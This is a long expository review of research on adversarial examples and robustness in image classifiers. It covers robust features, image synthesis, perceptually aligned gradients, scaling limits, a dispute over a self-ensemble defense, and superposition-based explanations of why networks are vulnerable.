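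### Recovering an image from its features

In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (2019), Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues examined the activations in a network's second-to-last layer. If these activations record what a photograph shows, two images with nearly the same activations should look alike. To test this, they altered a source photograph until its activations matched those of an unrelated target photograph, much as Ilyas and colleagues did to rebuild their training images.

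With a standard ResNet-50, the altered source image had almost the same activations as the target but still looked like the source. With a robust ResNet-50, it came to resemble the target, though it was not an exact copy. The robust network also produced images resembling the target when the search started from noise, and when the target came from a class missing from the training images.

They then limited how far the source image could change. The standard network's activations came close to the target's while the image stayed near the source, but the robust network's did so only once the limit was much larger than the one used in its training. Adversarial training therefore changed how the network responded to images far outside the training limit. It only requires stability within that limit, so the network could have stayed as erratic as before outside it.

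Engstrom and colleagues also searched for images that maximise a single activation. For the standard network, the results were mostly meaningless to people and often resembled the starting image, but for the robust network they contained recognisable patterns. The same pattern appeared from different starting images and in the test photographs that activated the unit most. When Szegedy and colleagues interpreted units in 2013, they had only such photographs as evidence. In the robust network, the photographs and the search results agree, although the researchers judged the patterns by eye. Feather and colleagues' later tests with metamers, which other people judged, support the same conclusion.

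Some of this resemblance to human vision comes directly from the people who train the network, because they choose a set of changes that humans ignore and train the network to ignore them too. Engstrom and colleagues therefore describe adversarial training as a way to build an assumption about features into the network. A surprising amount of resemblance results from an assumption as crude as a limit on the length of a perturbation.

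### Making pictures with a classifier

If a robust network's logit for "dog" depends on recognisable parts of dogs, raising that logit should draw a dog. Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, used PGD to do this. They drew a random starting image x₀ from a normal distribution with the same average and the same correlations between pixels as the real images of a class y, then looked for

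the x′ with the lowest loss L(x′, y) such that ‖x′ − x₀‖ ≤ ε.

Many of the resulting pictures looked fairly realistic. The starting image already had the typical colours and rough layout of the class, and the classifier supplied the details. This robust ImageNet network was only 45% accurate, so a network can evidently respond to recognisable parts of a class and still often choose the wrong class.

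On ImageNet, the robust classifier's pictures scored better than those from BigGAN, a leading image generator at the time, on one common measure of picture quality and worse on another. The Inception Score is high when a separate classifier labels the pictures confidently and they cover many classes. The robust classifier scored 259.0 and BigGAN 233.1. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares the statistics of generated and real images, and lower is better. The robust classifier scored 36.0 and BigGAN 7.4. Santurkar and colleagues give a plausible reason for the high Inception Score, which is that their pictures are in effect adversarial examples and so can also transfer to the classifier that computes the score.

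The same search could fill in missing parts of a photograph, turn a sketch of an animal into something like a photograph, or add stripes to a horse to make a zebra. But some classifiers trained to be robust in the ℓ∞ norm separated horses from zebras partly by the background, so the search changed the scenery instead of the animal. Adversarial training removes cues that a small perturbation can reverse, but removing a grassy background takes a large, visible change, so a robust network can still rely on the background as a shortcut.

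The gradients of robust classifiers are also useful to dedicated image generators. A diffusion model makes a picture by removing noise in many steps, and a classifier's gradients can steer those steps towards a chosen class. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) reports better pictures when the classifier is robust.

### Why a robust network's gradients trace objects

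The gradient of a logit with respect to the pixels is an image that shows how strongly each pixel affects the logit. For a standard network it usually looks like noise, but in 2018 Tsipras and colleagues noticed that for a robust network it often highlights the object. Researchers later called such gradients perceptually aligned.

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, offered an explanation based on the thin sheet that natural images occupy within the space of pixel arrays. Suppose someone adds a little random noise u, with standard deviation σ in every direction. A logit f then changes by about ∇f · u, and the average square of this change is σ²‖∇f‖². If the noise points only off the sheet, the average is σ²‖∇f_off‖², where ∇f_off is the part of the gradient that points off the sheet. The ratio of the two is

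‖∇f_off‖² / ‖∇f‖².

This ratio is also the share of the gradient that points off the sheet. So for small changes, a classifier is relatively insensitive to directions off the sheet exactly when its gradient points mostly along the sheet. In the earlier example of a tilted boundary, the classifier uses the sign of a + 10b, and b hardly varies in real images. The gradient of a + 10b is (1, 10), so 99% of its squared length points off the sheet. If training reduced the weight on b from 10 to 0.1, the share would fall to 1%.

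A gradient along the sheet could still highlight the background. To explain why it picks out the object, Srinivas and colleagues consider an ideal classifier that knows how likely every image is in every class. If the classes are equally common, the probability of class y is

p(y | x) = p(x | y) / Σⱼ p(x | j).

Suppose an image x consists of an object s and a background d, and the background varies independently of the object and its class. Then p(x | y) equals p(s | y) × p(d). The factor p(d) cancels when the ideal classifier applies Bayes' rule, so changing the background has no effect on its output, and its gradient is zero there. Srinivas and colleagues hypothesise that people find gradients meaningful exactly when they are confined to the object in this way.

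Adversarial training penalises sensitivity in every direction, so it is less obvious why it would leave a network sensitive mainly to changes along the sheet. Srinivas and colleagues argue that the network needs to respond to those changes to tell the classes apart, so the penalty can't remove that sensitivity without making classification worse. Responding to changes off the sheet doesn't help the network classify the training images, so the penalty can remove that sensitivity freely. This holds exactly for a linear classifier with a penalty on large weights. The best weights are a weighted sum of the training images, and they have no component in a direction in which the images never vary.

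Their experiments on CIFAR-10 fit this argument. They trained 18-layer ResNets with several methods and many penalty strengths, and used an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them, to estimate the directions of the sheet. With little or no penalty, the networks were more sensitive to changes off the sheet than along it. Strengthening the penalty at first reduced only their sensitivity to changes off the sheet. Beyond a certain strength, it also reduced their sensitivity to changes along the sheet, and accuracy fell steeply. The gradients were most natural at intermediate strengths, where accuracy was still high. Methods that use random noise instead of an adversarial search produced the same pattern.

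Another test added the letter "A" to MNIST digits as an irrelevant object. Even a standard network tolerated noise on the letter better than noise on the digit, and the difference was much larger for a robust network.

Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge that they have no rigorous explanation for why robust training has this effect in deep networks. Their evidence for a link to human perception is also indirect, because they compared the gradients with the output of a diffusion model rather than asking people to judge them. They measured similarity using AlexNet's activations.

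The estimate of the sheet may also be wrong, because an autoencoder has to discard information to compress an image, and faint patterns are probably among the first things it loses. If some of those patterns predict the class, as the MIT experiments with mislabelled images indicate, the method may count them as directions off the sheet. Adversarial training would then stop the classifier from using real evidence, as well as removing its arbitrary responses, and accuracy on ordinary images should fall.

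### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Robust networks are less accurate on ordinary images. Bunzel compared those on RobustBench with standard networks of the same or a closely related design. On CIFAR-10, the robust networks were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate at the 8/255 budget and 3.5 points less accurate at the ℓ2 budget of 0.5. The average gap was 8.5 points on ImageNet and 17.5 on CIFAR-100, which has images the same size as CIFAR-10's but a hundred classes. When Bunzel compared only networks of identical design, the CIFAR-100 gap was 14.0 points. If faint details help to separate similar classes, we would expect a larger gap with more classes, but the comparison can't rule out other reasons.

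Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, tried to recover some of the lost evidence. During adversarial training, they did not perturb the pixels that matter most for the class, as marked by a person or by the gradients of an existing robust network. The new network could then learn fragile patterns on the object but not in the background. They report that accuracy on ordinary images rose and robust accuracy held steady or rose, especially against small perturbations. This supports the idea that adversarial training normally erases useful patterns. However, protecting pixels also weakens the training attack, which by itself tends to raise accuracy on ordinary images.

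The best measured results have changed little recently. In Bunzel's survey, the leading CIFAR-10 network scores about 75%, and the entries all date from 2024 or earlier. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) ranks first a network by Bartoldson whose published score is lower, at 73.71%, so the ranking may come from an older version of the leaderboard. On ImageNet, the 30 robust networks in Bunzel's survey average 73.1% on ordinary images and 46.7% under attack at 4/255.

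### Features that work on other tasks

Robust networks are less accurate on the task they were trained for, but their features can be more useful for other tasks. Transfer learning, which is unrelated to the transfer of perturbations, means reusing a trained network for a new task. In *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2020), Salman, Ilyas and colleagues did this with standard and robust ImageNet networks on twelve other sets of images. In one version they kept the features fixed and trained only a new linear classifier on them, and in the other they retrained the whole network. The table gives the accuracies for five of the twelve sets.

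| Images | Fixed features, robust | Fixed features, standard | Whole network retrained, robust | Whole network retrained, standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.50% | 81.29% | 98.70% | 97.72% |
| CIFAR-100 | 81.16% | 60.08% | 89.22% | 86.20% |
| Aircraft types | 44.24% | 38.52% | 86.26% | 86.19% |
| Scenes (SUN397) | 58.80% | 56.02% | 64.97% | 63.90% |
| Flowers | 92.05% | 91.83% | 96.94% | 97.13% |

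With fixed features, the robust networks had higher average accuracy on all twelve data sets, although some differences were negligible. Retraining the whole network removed most of the advantage, so standard networks can learn what they lack from new labelled images.

Salman and colleagues suggest that accuracy and robustness each help, but that raising one usually lowers the other. Among six designs trained to the same high level of robustness, those with higher ImageNet accuracy also did better on CIFAR-10, and the relationship was even closer than among standard networks.

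The size of the advantage seems to depend on how much fine detail the images contain. The largest gains came on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, whose images lack fine detail at ImageNet's size because they must be enlarged sevenfold in each direction to reach it. The best training budgets for these sets were 3 and 1 in the ℓ2 norm, while budgets about ten times smaller worked better for most of the others. If enlargement turns each pixel into a block of 49, an ℓ2 length of 3 on the large image corresponds to about 0.43 on the small one, close to the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 0.5. When Salman and colleagues shrank the images in all twelve sets to 32 by 32 pixels and then enlarged them, the sets behaved much more alike.

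These results fit the view that standard networks depend on fine patterns, which are missing from enlarged images. They are weaker evidence that robust features are better in general, because the comparison used the best robustness level for each data set, and that level was low for most sets. Salman and colleagues leave open why robust features carry over so well.

### How far scale can go

Robust accuracy improves with larger networks and more training images. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured by how much. They used image generators to make up to 100 million training images like those of CIFAR-10. They trained convolutional networks with 6 to 316 million weights on different amounts of these synthetic images, and fitted the loss under attack with a formula of the form

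L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β,

where N is the number of weights, D the number of training images, and the other letters are constants. The second and third terms shrink as the network and the data set grow, but E remains however large they become. E and B also depend on the quality of the synthetic images, measured by FID.

According to the fit, the best use of ten times as much computation is to make both the network and the data set about three times as large. Earlier robust networks had too many weights for the number of images they trained on. A network with 79 million weights reached 71.59% robust accuracy with as much training computation as the previous leader, which had 267 million weights and reached 70.69%. A larger network, trained for longer on 500 million samples, reached the 73.71% score, with 93.68% accuracy on ordinary images.

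The formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with unlimited synthetic images as good as real ones. Reaching the level that Bartoldson and colleagues estimate for people would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, which they equate to roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best processors of 2024. Their best network took a little over 10²¹, so the prediction extends the curve by nearly nine powers of ten, and a different formula could fit the same measurements but imply a different limit. The prediction also assumes today's training methods and similar convolutional networks. The curve is more reliable close to the measurements, where it shows that robustness improves very slowly with scale alone.

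### When a permitted change alters what people see

A ceiling below 100% would make sense if some permitted perturbations change what the image shows. Bartoldson and colleagues tested this with the 2,629 perturbed test images that fooled their best network. Three team members and GPT-4, an OpenAI language model that also accepts images, classified them. The people were right about 64% of the time on average. If they had also correctly classified the 7,371 images that the network got right, their accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%.

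The team counted an image as valid if at least two of the four viewers named its original class, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of those, the network and most of the viewers chose the same wrong class. For instance, a perturbed image of a horse could look like a different animal. The other invalid images no longer showed anything clear.

A person no longer sees the original class in these 727 images, so they are not adversarial examples in the usual sense. Researchers usually assume that a change of 8/255 is too small to have this effect. That is probably true for standard networks, where the perturbations look like noise. Much of that noise does not affect a robust network, so an attack on it has to alter parts of the picture that people also use to recognize the object. CIFAR-10 images are also so small that a few altered pixels can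 make up an ear or a wing.

The perturbations may not have caused all 727. People's accuracy on the perturbed images was 25% lower than on the untouched versions, which means they misread at least a tenth of the untouched versions too. Three viewers from the research team are also a small and unusual sample. Redgrave and Czajka tested instead whether people notice that an image has been altered at all, which is a much easier effect to produce than making them mistake one class for another. People almost always missed the smallest perturbations but noticed larger ones with some consistency.

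Even if this result is taken at face value, invalid images explain only 28% of the network's failures under attack. Leaving them out raises its robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%. By the team's rule, people could still recognise the images in the other 1,902 failures. The match between the predicted ceiling and people's score, both near 90%, may also be a coincidence. The ceiling is for an unlimited network facing attacks designed to fool it, whereas the people looked at images designed to fool one particular network.

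### The dispute over self-ensembles

Robust training takes a lot of computation, and Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, claimed similar robustness without robust training. They started from the idea that people see an object through a stream of slightly different views, as the eyes move and the image on the retina blurs and shifts. Their network receives several copies of each image at the same time. The copies are reduced to 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels across and enlarged again, with random noise, small shifts and changes of colour and contrast.

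Fort and Lakshminarayanan also used the network's earlier layers. When a perturbation makes a network label a dog "car", a simple classifier applied to an intermediate layer's activations often still outputs "dog". This directly supports the possibility that a fooled network still represents the original object. They combined the predictions from many layers using a rule called CrossMax, which limits the influence of any single layer.

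Suppose three layers give "dog" and "car" the logits (5, 1), (4, 2) and (0, 30), because a perturbation has fooled only the last one. The averages are 3 and 11, so averaging gives "car". CrossMax first subtracts each layer's highest logit, which gives (0, −4), (0, −2) and (−30, 0). It then subtracts the highest value for each class, which changes nothing here because both are zero. The median is 0 for "dog" and −2 for "car", so the answer stays "dog".

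Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported robust accuracy of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack at 8/255, and 78% and 51% after adding some adversarial training. Adversarial attacks on the network also changed images in ways people could recognise. They proposed that a network whose adversarial perturbations usually make sense to people will also be robust.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained such networks with the published code, without adversarial training, and attacked them more carefully. The table shows the networks' accuracy on 100 test images as the attack became stronger.

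| Attack within 8/255 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| PGD on a copy that averages the layers instead of using CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same, with gradients averaged over the random changes | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same, with more steps and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

AutoAttack failed because the random changes and CrossMax had made the loss so jagged that its gradients were little help in the search, not because successful perturbations were rare.

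An earlier version of this evaluation reported accuracies near zero, but its attack exceeded the limit on changes to the image. In *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, Fort (2025) showed that the attack ran for up to 20 rounds, each allowing a further change of 8/255 from the previous result. The total change could reach 160/255, enough to obscure the picture. With the correct limit, Fort found a preliminary robust accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100, using a stronger version of the network that combines all 54 layers of the design. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged the mistake, and the table gives their corrected figures.

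The remaining disagreement is fairly small. The best attacks reduced accuracy on CIFAR-100 to 13.6% in the corrected evaluation and to just over 20% in Fort's, which tested a different version of the network. Both figures are far below the 48% originally reported. The largest networks in the original study, and those with added adversarial training, have not had the same independent test.

Fort also argues that a network's answer should not count as a failure when people looking at the perturbed image give the same answer. At a lecture in November 2024, he showed the audience two perturbed images and a short list of classes. Most people called a perturbed house a road and a perturbed sea a mountain, as the network did. This agrees with Bartoldson and colleagues' human check, but two chosen images and a limited list of answers can't show how common such cases are. Zhang and colleagues found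 that some of their own perturbations looked meaningful and others did not.

The dispute does establish that perceptually aligned gradients don't guarantee robustness. Srinivas and colleagues' ratio helps explain why, because it measures the share of a gradient that points along the sheet of natural images but not the gradient's length. A network could respond only to recognisable features, yet so steeply that a small change alters its answer. Forcing gradients to be aligned may still help, since Srinivas and colleagues cite work by Ganz and colleagues in which it increased robustness.

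### Models trained on images and text from the web

All these networks learned from fixed lists of classes and fairly small collections of photographs. CLIP learned from captioned web images, which were far more numerous and varied. This variety should make some shortcuts less useful. For example, a faint trace left by one camera can't predict "frog" when the frog photos come from thousands of cameras.

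CLIP is still vulnerable to adversarial examples. Salvatore and colleagues cite a study of such attacks from January 2021, the month CLIP was released. They also found that a search can produce noise that CLIP scores as a strong match for a caption. Fort and Lakshminarayanan include CLIP among the models that small perturbations fool. If artefacts of particular data sets were the main cause of adversarial examples, training on such varied images should have made CLIP much more robust. Its vulnerability is easier to explain if the cause is fragile patterns that belong to the objects themselves, or something inside the networks.

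Training on captions also introduces a new kind of error. In 2021, researchers at OpenAI stuck a handwritten label reading "iPod" on an apple, and CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. The image resembles those in which shape and texture conflict. It isn't an adversarial example within a small budget, because the label is plainly visible. On the web, words in a picture often match its caption, so a model can do well in training by reading them. A person also reads the label but knows that it doesn't change what the object is.

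Fort and Lakshminarayanan used CLIP to show that the search method affects what a perturbation looks like. They built the perturbation as a sum of patterns at several resolutions, from very coarse to fine, instead of changing each pixel separately. When they searched for a perturbation to match a caption, this method produced recognisable pictures, although CLIP had no robust training. Recognisable changes are therefore not enough to show that a network is robust, because the search method may have favoured patterns that people can see.

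The same method produced perturbations that transferred to large vision-language models, which describe images and answer questions about them. These models include GPT-4, according to Zhang and colleagues. They differ from small classifiers in training data, size and the form of their answers, so the transfer suggests that some sensitivities persist despite all three differences. But the perturbations came from a specially designed search, so their success doesn't show how often ordinary perturbations would work. Newer models have also since replaced GPT-4.

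In Bartoldson and colleagues' human check, the three people correctly classified about 64% of the 2,629 images that had fooled the robust network. GPT-4 classified only 44% of them correctly, even though nobody had designed the perturbations to fool it. Some of the difference may come from the size of the images. GPT-4 may find any photograph of 32 by 32 pixels difficult, and it did not classify the untouched versions for comparison.

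## From 2020: How networks learn and store features

Comparing trained standard and robust networks shows that adversarial training changes their features, but it doesn't explain how the fragile features arose. From 2020, several researchers analyzed ordinary training mathematically to find out. They proved, for small networks and artificial data, that gradient descent can produce a fragile network even when a robust one would fit the training data just as well. From 2022, other researchers studied how networks store many features in a limited number of dimensions.

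### Small mixtures in the weights

Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Feature Purification*, studied artificial images built from a large stock of patterns, with only a few patterns in each image:

x = Mz + ξ.

The columns of M are d patterns at right angles to each other, z lists how strongly each one is present, and ξ is random noise. Only about k of z's d entries are nonzero, where k is less than √d. The class, 1 or −1, is the sign of a weighted sum of the entries of z. The network has one layer of hidden units with the ReLU activation, which passes on a positive sum and outputs zero otherwise. An offset lets each unit ignore weak readings.

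A robust network for this task has units that each respond to a single pattern, and ordinary training almost finds it. Some units happen to start with weights that point slightly more towards one pattern than towards the others, and training strengthens that pattern. But Allen-Zhu and Li proved that the weights of such a unit end up as roughly

Mⱼ + (k/d) · (weighted sum of all the other patterns),

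where Mⱼ is the unit's own pattern. They call the second part a dense mixture.

Suppose there are a million patterns and an image contains 400 of them, each with a strength of 0.05 or −0.05. The class is the sign of the sum of the strengths. If 210 are positive and 190 negative, the sum is 1, and the image has an ℓ2 length of 1. The network adds up its units' readings, ignoring any with an absolute value below 0.025. The mixture has a weight of 0.0004 (400/1,000,000), so it changes the reading for each pattern in the image by less than 1%. Together, these changes raise the output from 1 to 1.16, which is still positive, so the answer is correct.

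Lowering the strength of each of the million patterns by 0.00001 is a change with an ℓ2 length of only 0.01. The sum over all patterns falls by 10, so the mixture lowers each of the 400 readings by 0.004. The output falls by 1.6, to −0.44, and the answer is wrong. Without the mixtures, the same change would lower the output from 1 to 0.996, and no change of that length could lower it below 0.8.

The mixtures form because of how gradient descent updates the weights. Each step adds images of class 1 to a unit's weights and subtracts images of class −1, using only images the unit responds to. Every pattern agrees with the class slightly more often than not, so each step adds a little of every pattern. Ordinary images contain too few patterns for the mixture to affect the loss much, so training does little to remove it. Allen-Zhu and Li found that mixtures accumulate even when the units start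 as pure patterns.

The proof holds even with unlimited training images and a penalty on large weights, so a shortage of data does not cause this fragility. The mixture points in the same direction whatever the starting weights, so one perturbation fools every network trained on the same kind of data, which would explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks. Because this direction correlates with the class on average, it also meets Ilyas and colleagues' definition of a useful, non-robust feature.

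Adversarial training removes the mixtures while changing the weights only slightly, a process Allen-Zhu and Li call feature purification. They proved that training this network against a single-step attack is enough to make it robust to every perturbation within the budget. They also compared weights before and after adversarial training in AlexNet and a 34-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, and they report that most units' weights changed little. The ResNet's robust accuracy rose from 0% to over 42%, while its ordinary accuracy fell from over 80% to over 65%.

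This is weaker evidence than the proof. Adversarial training started from the finished standard network instead of the usual random weights, which makes similar weights more likely. Similar weights also don't show that what changed was a dense mixture, since nobody has a list of the patterns that make up real photographs. The fragility also depends on the data, not only on gradient descent. Allen-Zhu and Li note that for some simpler data, such as well-spread normal distributions with a linear rule for the class, ordinary training finds the most robust classifier directly.

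### Fragile networks with smaller weights

Many settings of a network's weights fit the same training images, and gradient descent tends to reach some of them more than others. Researchers call this tendency implicit bias and usually study it to explain why networks generalise well. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) used it in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* to explain why networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples.

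They started from an earlier theorem about what happens when training continues long after a ReLU network has fitted every training image. With the usual losses, the weights approach a direction that satisfies the mathematical conditions for a solution (though it may not be the best one) to this problem:

minimise ‖θ‖² such that y · f(x) ≥ 1 for every training image x,

where θ stands for all the weights and f(x) is an output whose sign gives the class. In a linear classifier, the smallest weights place the boundary as far as possible from the nearest images. In a network with a hidden layer, small weights can make the classifier more fragile.

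Vardi and colleagues illustrate this with images that each have a single bright pixel. Suppose there are 10,000 images of 10,000 pixels each, split evenly between two classes, and each bright pixel has a value of 100. Both of the following networks have one hidden unit per image and output exactly 1 or −1 on every training image.

| | Weight on the unit's own pixel | Offset | Change needed to reverse the answer (ℓ2) |
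|---|---|---|---|
| Robust network | 0.02 | −1 | at least 50 |
| Fragile network | 0.01 | 0 | 2.8 or less |

In the robust network, the offset keeps the other 9,999 units well below the point where they respond, so a change shorter than 50 can affect only one unit. In the fragile network, every unit is on the verge of responding. Raising the 5,000 pixels that belong to the other class by 0.04 each adds 5,000 × 0.04 × 0.01 = 2 to the evidence for that class, which moves the output from 1 to −1. Yet the fragile network has smaller weights, so it is the better solution to the problem above.

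The general theorem applies to networks with one hidden layer of any width, trained on m images of length √d that are nearly at right angles to each other, with a fair share in each class. Some such network tolerates changes of length on the order of √d, but training leads to one that a change on the order of √(d/m) can fool. The same perturbation, up to its sign, works on every training image and depends only on the training set, much like the universal perturbations found in 2016. Robustness may require a large network, as Bubeck and Sellke's theorem suggests, but extra width doesn't prevent this vulnerability.

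The theorem applies only when there are few training images relative to the number of dimensions, and it covers only perturbations of the training images. In experiments, Vardi and colleagues found the same weakness with many more images than the theorem allows. Widening the network from 100 to 8,000 units hardly changed the size of the perturbation. But these images were random points with random labels, so the networks could only memorise them.

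Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, extended the result to networks that generalise. They studied images that form clusters around centres nearly at right angles to one another, where all images in a cluster have the same class. They proved that training produces a network that classifies new images accurately but can still be fooled by a small perturbation, even though a robust network exists. This holds however large the training set is. In this setting, therefore, the same bias in training prevents harmful overfitting and causes fragility.

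Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, analysed how the weights change during training on similar data. They proved that each hidden unit learns roughly the average of all the cluster centres in its class, instead of a single centre. Ignoring constants, this lowers the size of the perturbation needed to change the network's output from √d to √(d/k), where d is the number of dimensions and k is the number of clusters. With 10,000 dimensions and 100 clusters, it falls from 100 to 10. When the labels name the cluster instead of the class, ordinary training finds the robust network. They report that more detailed labels also improved robustness in experiments on real images.

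The choice of activation also affects robustness. *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (2024) reports that replacing the ReLU with a polynomial version can make training favour robust networks on clustered data. In these proofs, fragility therefore comes from a combination of data, activation and training method. Photographs don't form clusters at right angles, and practical networks have many layers, so it is unclear how much of the fragility of practical networks comes from this combination.

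### More features than dimensions

In Allen-Zhu and Li's model there are as many dimensions as patterns, so each pattern can have a direction at right angles to all the others. A real network often has fewer dimensions than patterns. For example, an 18-layer ResNet computes its logits for the thousand ImageNet classes from 512 numbers. If a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition, their directions can't all be at right angles to each other, so the features interfere.

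To see why, suppose feature i has the direction vᵢ, a vector of length 1, and is active with strength aᵢ. The layer's activations are

h = Σᵢ aᵢvᵢ.

The network reads feature j by measuring how far h extends in the direction vⱼ:

vⱼ · h = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vᵢ · vⱼ), summed over all i other than j.

The first term is the correct value, and the sum is the interference. The sum is zero if the directions are at right angles, because vᵢ · vⱼ is then zero for every pair. With superposition, some interference remains, but it is usually small if few features are active at once. Networks can also use negative offsets to ignore weak readings. An attacker can overcome this by activating many overlapping features together, so that their small contributions add up.

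Suppose a layer stores the evidence for four classes in only two dimensions, with class 1 pointing right, class 2 up, class 3 left and class 4 down. The network's score for each class is then the evidence for that class minus the evidence for the class in the opposite direction. For example, the score for class 1 is the evidence for class 1 minus the evidence for class 3, and the score for class 3 is the same number with the opposite sign.

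| | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Class 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original evidence | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Original score | 1 | 0.3 | −1 | −0.3 |
| Changed evidence | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| New score | 0.64 | 0.66 | −0.64 | −0.66 |

Each value has changed by 0.18, and class 1 still has the most evidence, but the network now answers class 2. Half of the effect comes from classes 3 and 4, which seem irrelevant to the choice between classes 1 and 2. Raising the evidence for class 3 lowers the score for class 1, and lowering the evidence for class 4 raises the score for class 2. With four dimensions, each score would equal the evidence for its class, and the network would still answer class 1.

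### Changing the amount of superposition

In 2022, Nelson Elhage and colleagues proposed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that this interference might be linked to adversarial examples. They trained small networks to compress a list of feature values into fewer numbers and then reconstruct the list. When each feature was rarely active, the networks stored more features per dimension and became easier to attack.

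Liv Gorton and Owen Lewis extended the experiment in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, using networks that compress 100 features into 20 numbers. They trained 30 networks on data in which features were active with different frequencies, then attacked them with changes a tenth as long as the average input. Networks with more superposition were generally more vulnerable, but vulnerability dipped when the networks arranged features in pairs pointing in opposite directions.

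Gorton and Lewis also tested the effect in reverse and found that adversarial training made the networks store fewer features per dimension. In one comparison, it halved the average interference. These networks were often more robust than expected from their amount of superposition. Gorton and Lewis think some arrangements of features are easier to exploit than others, even when the number of features is the same.

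In practical networks, Gorton and Lewis could test only how robustness affects superposition, because they had no way to control superposition itself. They took 18-layer ResNets that Salman and colleagues had trained on ImageNet with different amounts of adversarial training. Since nobody knows which features these networks store, they estimated superposition with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network trained to rebuild a layer's activations from a few directions, chosen from a much larger set. With the same number of active directions, the autoencoders rebuilt the activations of more robust networks more accurately, which Gorton and Lewis interpret as a sign of less superposition.

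There is at least one other explanation, though they could think of none. If robust networks respond to fewer faint patterns, their activations may vary in fewer ways, which would make the activations easier to rebuild even if the features overlapped just as much.

PGD increased the number of active directions in the last stage of the network from 126 to 351 on average, while a single-step attack increased it by only 2%. The PGD result fits the idea that attacks combine many interfering features. However, the autoencoders learned from ordinary images, so they may need more directions for adversarial images just because the activations are unusual.

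If superposition is the main cause of adversarial examples, a robust network can store fewer features, because it has to avoid interference between them. Gorton and Lewis suggest that this would explain why adversarial training lowers accuracy on ordinary images.

### Predicting the perturbation

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2026), Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues tested whether the arrangement of features predicts which perturbations succeed. They began with an artificial task much like the four-class example. Each input value is evidence for one class, and the correct answer is the class with the most total evidence. The researchers can therefore calculate the true class after any perturbation, without asking people what they see.

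The network compresses an input x into a few numbers, h = Wx, and computes a score w_c · h for each class c. A perturbation δ changes the difference between the scores for a wrong class t and the correct class s by

(w_t − w_s) · Wδ = δ · Wᵀ(w_t − w_s),

where Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns exchanged. For a given ℓ2 length, this change is largest when δ points in the same direction as Wᵀ(w_t − w_s). In the four-class example, the vector w₂ − w₁ is (−1, 1). Its products with the four class directions are −1, 1, 1 and −1, which are exactly the signs of the changes in the table.

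Stevinson and colleagues used cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, to compare this formula with the perturbations that PGD found. The similarity was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in 10 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 in 30. For random directions it was 0.

Some of this agreement is expected because the network is linear. The formula is therefore the gradient of the difference between two scores, and PGD follows gradients whether or not there is superposition. Other kinds of attack are more informative. In a further test with 90 classes, the similarity was 0.97 for PGD, 0.79 for an attack that estimates gradients from the network's outputs, and 0.55 for the gradient-free Square Attack.

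Removing the compression is a better test of whether superposition is the cause. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, it learned directions at right angles to each other, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. Any change large enough to alter the answer also altered which class had the most evidence. With a two-dimensional hidden layer, robust accuracy fell from 98.7% for two classes to 75.8% for four, 31.0% for six and 11.1% for eight.

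Robust accuracy was 98.7%, and 92.0% for five classes in five dimensions, even though no attack succeeded. The difference may come from how the researchers counted errors. Robust accuracy also counts ordinary mistakes as errors, and it may count changes that give another class the most evidence, whereas the 1,000 attacks counted as successful only if the true class stayed the same.

### Why similar arrangements share perturbations

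The formula also gives an explanation for transfer. If one network's arrangement of features is a rotated copy of another's, the angles between feature directions are the same in both, so the same perturbation is the most effective against both.

Suppose a second network swaps classes 3 and 4 in the example, so that class 4 points left and class 3 points down. The score for class 1 is then the evidence for class 1 minus the evidence for class 4, which is 0.8 before the perturbation. The perturbation lowers both values by 0.18, so the score stays at 0.8. The score for class 2 similarly stays at 0.5, so the perturbation that fooled the first network has no effect on the second.

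Stevinson and colleagues tested this by controlling which features tended to be active together. Networks place features that are often active together where they interfere less, so stronger correlations in the data leave fewer good arrangements. For each kind of data, the researchers trained ten networks from different starting weights and compared all 45 pairs of networks.

| Activity of the features | Similarity of arrangements (6 classes, 2 dimensions) | Perturbations that transferred |
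|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.18 | 5% |
| Correlated in pairs | 0.47 | 33% |
| Correlated across all classes | 0.92 | 98% |

This explains how two networks can learn equally accurate rules from the same data and still have different weaknesses. The dense mixtures don't explain that, because they point in the same direction in every network trained on the same data. But the figures come from the artificial task, so they don't show how much of the transfer between image classifiers has this cause.

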